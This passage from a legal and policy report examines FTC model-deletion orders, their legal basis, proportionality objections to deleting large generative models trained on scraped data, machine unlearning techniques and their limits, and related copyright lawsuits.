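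Hughes and Whitford point out that the FTC's $10 million COPPA settlement with Disney required no deletion either. This is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seems, because it is not clear that Disney had a model to delete. According to Mufarrige, the FTC alleged that Disney had mislabeled videos on YouTube and that YouTube had then collected children's data.

The FTC's newer statements point toward other tools. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, the agency asked Congress to restore its power to recover money, a power it lost in the *AMG* ruling. Kaminski had suggested that some commissioners saw model deletion as a substitute for that power. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' answers away from accuracy for undisclosed reasons. As DiResta describes it, the proposal concerns what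 companies tell their users and does not address training data.

### The legal footing

Companies agreed to every order after Cambridge Analytica. In the 2024 settlements, for example, the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC invited public comment for 30 days before making the orders final. The Avast settlement drew two comments. Judges entered the Kurbo, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid orders, but in each case they approved terms the parties had already accepted. The ten orders therefore don't show what the FTC could win from a company that refused to settle.

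If a company refused, the FTC could ask a court for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b). Wilf-Townsend explains that the court would weigh both sides' interests and the public interest. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC would not have to prove an irreparable injury that money could not compensate. Rebecca Slaughter, the former commissioner, found a further basis in the agency's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Neither standard defines when destroying a model goes too far, so the outcome would depend heavily on the facts and the judge.

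In 2025 Wilf-Townsend found that no court had ruled on model deletion and that no statute or regulation dealt with it specifically. The 2026 accounts by DiResta, Hutson, and Hughes and Whitford mention no such ruling or statute. The FTC's retreat makes an early court test less likely, since a company has nothing to challenge unless the agency tries to make it delete a model.

A private lawsuit could therefore produce the first ruling. The Copyright Act expressly allows, but does not require, courts to order the destruction of articles "by means of which" unlawful copies can be reproduced, and some plaintiffs argue that this covers AI models. By February 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints about generative AI had explicitly asked for the models to be destroyed, according to a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites. A ruling for a copyright owner would not settle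 what the FTC can demand under Section 5, although the tests for an injunction are similar.

### Will the states take over?

Hutson and Winters had urged state enforcers to seek model deletion too. The one state example in Wilf-Townsend's review is Texas, which asked for it when suing Meta under the state's biometric privacy law. The request shows that at least one attorney general's office considered the remedy available under state law, but not that a court would order it. State legislatures have done more to regulate how companies collect data than what happens to models afterwards. Hutson points to Maryland, which requires companies to collect only the minimum data they need for a given purpose. A law like that gives an attorney general more violations to pursue, and so more opportunities to ask for model deletion.

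On the podcast, Hutson said that regulators had mostly failed to police the limits of privacy law, and that the "one place" he would point to as an exception was the FTC under Lina Khan. The dates largely support him, since eight of the ten orders came during Khan's time as chair, which began in June 2021. The other two, Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, came earlier, so Khan's FTC expanded a remedy that already existed.

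Hutson doubted whether state attorneys general and data protection authorities had the "political will" to make AI companies delete their models. His latest research grew partly out of conversations with attorneys general's offices, which told him that companies often respond to deletion demands by saying it is technically impossible to remove data from a trained model.

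## Can model deletion be applied to large generative models trained on scraped data?

None of the FTC's ten model deletion orders was against a developer of large generative models, which produce text or images for almost any purpose. The companies in those cases mostly used data from their own customers, or from people they tracked, for a fairly narrow product. Developers of generative models gather text and images from across the web. Any unlawful data may be a tiny part of the total, scattered among billions of other items, and the model may have many lawful uses.

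### What scraped datasets contain

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The curators had used software to blur faces, but by the audit's estimate it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off.

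On these figures, about one image in 94,000 is a résumé and about one in 128 shows a face that the software missed. Personal data can therefore make up a small share of a dataset and still affect many people. However, the audit counted personal data, which is not always unlawful to use.

People have downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times. It is unclear whether any major commercial model used them, because developers often do not disclose their training data. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

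An enforcer can seek model deletion only if someone has broken the law, and US state privacy laws often exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow that exemption. On the University of Washington School of Law podcast, Hutson argued that a company collecting billions of items cannot know whether each person chose to make their information public. Someone else may have posted a photograph or document without the person's knowledge.

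A narrower exemption would give state enforcers more violations to pursue. It would also mean that almost every large model contained some unlawful data, so the question of proportion would arise in almost every case. The FTC's difficulty under Section 5 is that a company that scrapes strangers' photographs has usually promised them nothing, whereas Everalbum broke promises to its own users. The FTC would therefore probably have to argue that the scraping was unfair rather than deceptive.

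### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's usual wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because "in whole or in part" covers a model no matter how little unlawful data went into it. The enforcer need not show that the data made the model more valuable or more harmful, or that the company knew about it. He thinks the wording was reasonable in cases like Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, where the models were probably specialized tools that depended heavily on the unlawful data.

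A large language model depends much less on any one source. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009 percent of that total. If including those works had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy a model that could probably write software and translate documents just as well without them.

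Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model on 10 trillion tokens, 10 million of which it obtained unlawfully. Those tokens are one millionth of the data, so their proportional share of the training cost is $100. Under the FTC's usual wording, the company would still have to destroy the whole model.

The $100 figure can understate what the data contributed, because the value of data depends on its quality as well as its amount. If the 10 million tokens were confidential medical notes and the company sold its model to hospitals, the notes could account for many of its sales. The training cost also doesn't measure the harm to patients if the model repeats what is in the notes. But even if each of those tokens were worth a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the training cost would still be only about $100,000.

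Suppose another company builds a face recognition model entirely from photographs it obtained unlawfully. Without the photographs, the company would have no model, so deleting the model takes away roughly what the company gained.

Wilf-Townsend also worries about how the rule would affect lawsuits. If OpenAI could be forced to delete its main models for unlawfully using one 500-word blog post, the post's author could demand a settlement based on the models' value, however small the author's own loss. An agency might use this power sparingly, but he doubts that private plaintiffs would. The risk could also discourage companies from building useful models.

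### What a judge should weigh

Wilf-Townsend would have a judge start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is likely appropriate. If not, the judge should consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

A company's culpability could justify deletion even when deletion costs the company more than it gained. As an example of repeated misconduct, he cites the FTC's allegation that Amazon discovered several times that it had not deleted Alexa users' location data and failed each time to fix the problem. A developer that relied in good faith on a supplier's description of a dataset would have a better case for keeping its model.

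On hardship, he compares the developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds a few feet over a neighbor's boundary. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small and removal would be very expensive, and the builder pays the neighbor for the land. A developer could make a similar argument if the unlawful data was minor, it had no reason to suspect a problem, and the model was unlikely to do much further harm. The argument would be much weaker if the model kept revealing private information and nobody could prevent it. The judge should also consider other people, including businesses and researchers who rely on the model.

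Narrower remedies include filters that block certain outputs and further training that changes how the model responds. A court could also make the developer pay a fee each time the model produces something too close to the plaintiff's work. But a judge would need technical help to supervise any of these, and Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion may sometimes be preferable because it is simpler to administer.

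### The case for deleting the whole model

The strongest argument for full deletion is that a strictly proportional remedy would hardly deter anyone. A company that spends $100 million on a model would not change its plans to avoid losing $100, particularly if it might never be caught.

Proportionality can also favor companies that collect more data, because each additional scrape makes every individual's claim look smaller. If the company in the invented example had used only 1 trillion tokens, the same unlawful data would have made up ten times as large a share. Wilf-Townsend partly answers this by suggesting that courts consider many small claims together, since they might jointly justify deletion when one alone would not.

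He points out that developers often cannot trace every item in a huge dataset, so a violation could be in good faith. But a developer chooses to collect more than it can check. If a court accepts the inability to trace data as an excuse, companies have a reason not to look closely at their data, which is the opposite of the "dataset accountability" that Hutson and Winters wanted. A court could avoid this by treating indiscriminate collection as culpable.

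### Three kinds of machine unlearning

Much of this dispute would disappear if companies could remove unlawful data from a model and keep the rest. Machine unlearning techniques try to do this, or at least to suppress the data's effects. Hutson and colleagues divide them into structural removal, approximate retraining and output suppression.

Structural removal means retraining all or part of the model without the data. A developer can avoid retraining from scratch by using sharding, which means splitting the training data into separate shards, training a smaller model on each, and combining their predictions. If the developer later has to remove some data, only the smaller models that used it need retraining.

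With 20 equal shards, removing data confined to one shard means retraining about 5 percent of the system. In the invented example, that would cost roughly $5 million instead of $100 million. If the data is spread over all 20 shards, the company has to retrain everything. When documents are scattered at random, ten would fall into about eight of the 20 shards on average, and 100 would reach nearly all of them.

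Sharding therefore works best if the developer groups data by source or type before training, which requires planning and good records. Hutson's example on the podcast is a separate model for biometric data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can add structural removal to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. They also say these methods are very expensive for models of that size.

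Approximate retraining adjusts the weights of an existing model to weaken the influence of chosen data. Hutson and colleagues describe an attempt by the researchers Eldan and Russinovich to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. They identified the words most closely associated with the books and retrained the model using neutral replacements. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. However, traces of the data can remain, and researchers can sometimes work out by querying a model retrained this way that a supposedly forgotten record was in its training data.

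Output suppression is meant to hide the data's influence from users, but it doesn't remove that influence from the model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that checks its answers. Both are quick and inexpensive, but users keep finding prompts that get around them. The company also keeps the benefit of the data, so Hutson and colleagues say suppression should not count as deletion.

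### What unlearning cannot guarantee

Even removing all the data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing similar material. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognizable Mickey because it learned from people's personal photographs of the character. Similarly, a model might infer someone's illness from details in a user's prompt and what it learned about similar people, without ever having used that person's records.

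It can also be hard to decide what to remove. If a person asks a developer to remove pictures of them, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs or pictures with them in the background. A filter, meanwhile, may need to store a person's address to recognize and block it. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, though they think it can help with some narrower goals.

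How much these limits matter depends on the enforcer's aim. Retraining a model without unlawful data takes away what the company gained from that data, even if the new model can produce something similar from lawful sources. But a good filter may help more than retraining if the aim is to stop a model from revealing a home address.

There is also no agreed test for whether a model has forgotten something. Hutson and colleagues suggest that an auditor could repeat a shard's retraining and check that the weights match. This would work only if the company controlled every source of randomness in training, because even changing the order of the examples can produce a different model. Access to the model from both before and after the removal can also help an attacker discover whose data the company removed.

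### How Hutson's position developed

In 2024, Hutson and Winters urged enforcers to use model deletion more. Hutson and colleagues still support it in the 2026 article but accept much of Wilf-Townsend's objection. They write that destroying a model over one person's data among billions of training examples would be "an extreme and arguably disproportionate step".

They propose orders that require a company to remove the unlawful data if that is feasible, and to delete the model if it is not. An order would name acceptable methods, set deadlines and require tests. A company that failed to comply would have to delete part or all of the model. The terms could be stricter for a company that broke the law deliberately. Full deletion could also be justified from the start if the unlawful data was widespread in the model, or if the company could not separate it from the lawful data.

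This 2026 proposal reverses the exception in the Ring order, which let Ring keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. Under the proposal, a company that cannot remove the data loses the model. This also conflicts with Wilf-Townsend's view, because a company's inability to sort its data would count against it, whereas he treats the difficulty of tracing data as a possible sign of innocence.

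The proposal depends heavily on what "feasible" means. For a large model already in use, approximate retraining is affordable but may leave the company with much of the benefit. If the enforcer insists on certain removal, the company has to discard the model and train a new one, which amounts to full deletion with permission to rebuild. The middle course is more promising for future models whose developers plan for removal from the start.

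Hutson and colleagues also want orders to cover derivative models. A developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or build the larger one into other products, and deleting only the original would leave these derivatives in place. The FTC's early orders covered models developed "using" the unlawful data, so it is debatable whether that wording covers a model trained only on another model's outputs. Hutson and colleagues would require companies to list every derivative and then repair or retrain it.

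Even a broad order could not recover copies of a model that its developer has already released. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta would not bind the many people who hold copies of its Llama models. Deletion might therefore do little for the people whose data Meta had used, although he also thinks it could be unfair to let a developer benefit from having spread its model so widely.

### Lawsuits over generative models

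The New York Times made the best-known request to destroy generative models when it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. It asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT or other language model that contains its work, along with the training data. The newspaper would first have to show that OpenAI infringed its copyright. Bogen and colleagues report that in the most similar earlier cases, courts treated copies made while producing something new as fair use, which copyright law permits. Courts had also so far rejected claims that generative models are derivative works of their training data.

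Even if the Times won, the judge could refuse to order destruction. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion might be justified if OpenAI had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. A private plaintiff who wins can also accept payment to let the developer keep its model. The FTC could not do this as easily, because it would be taking money to let a company keep benefiting from a violation.

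Cases like Getty Images' copyright dispute with Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, could have a narrower outcome than model deletion. Hutson and colleagues cite speculation that a settlement might require Stability AI to stop the model from generating certain images, a form of output suppression.

When Wilf-Townsend reviewed the law in 2025, no court had ordered a generative model destroyed. The FTC's closest case, against Rytr, did not concern training data. In 2026, Hutson and colleagues still described orders to remove personal information from generative AI services as something the FTC or a state might seek in future.
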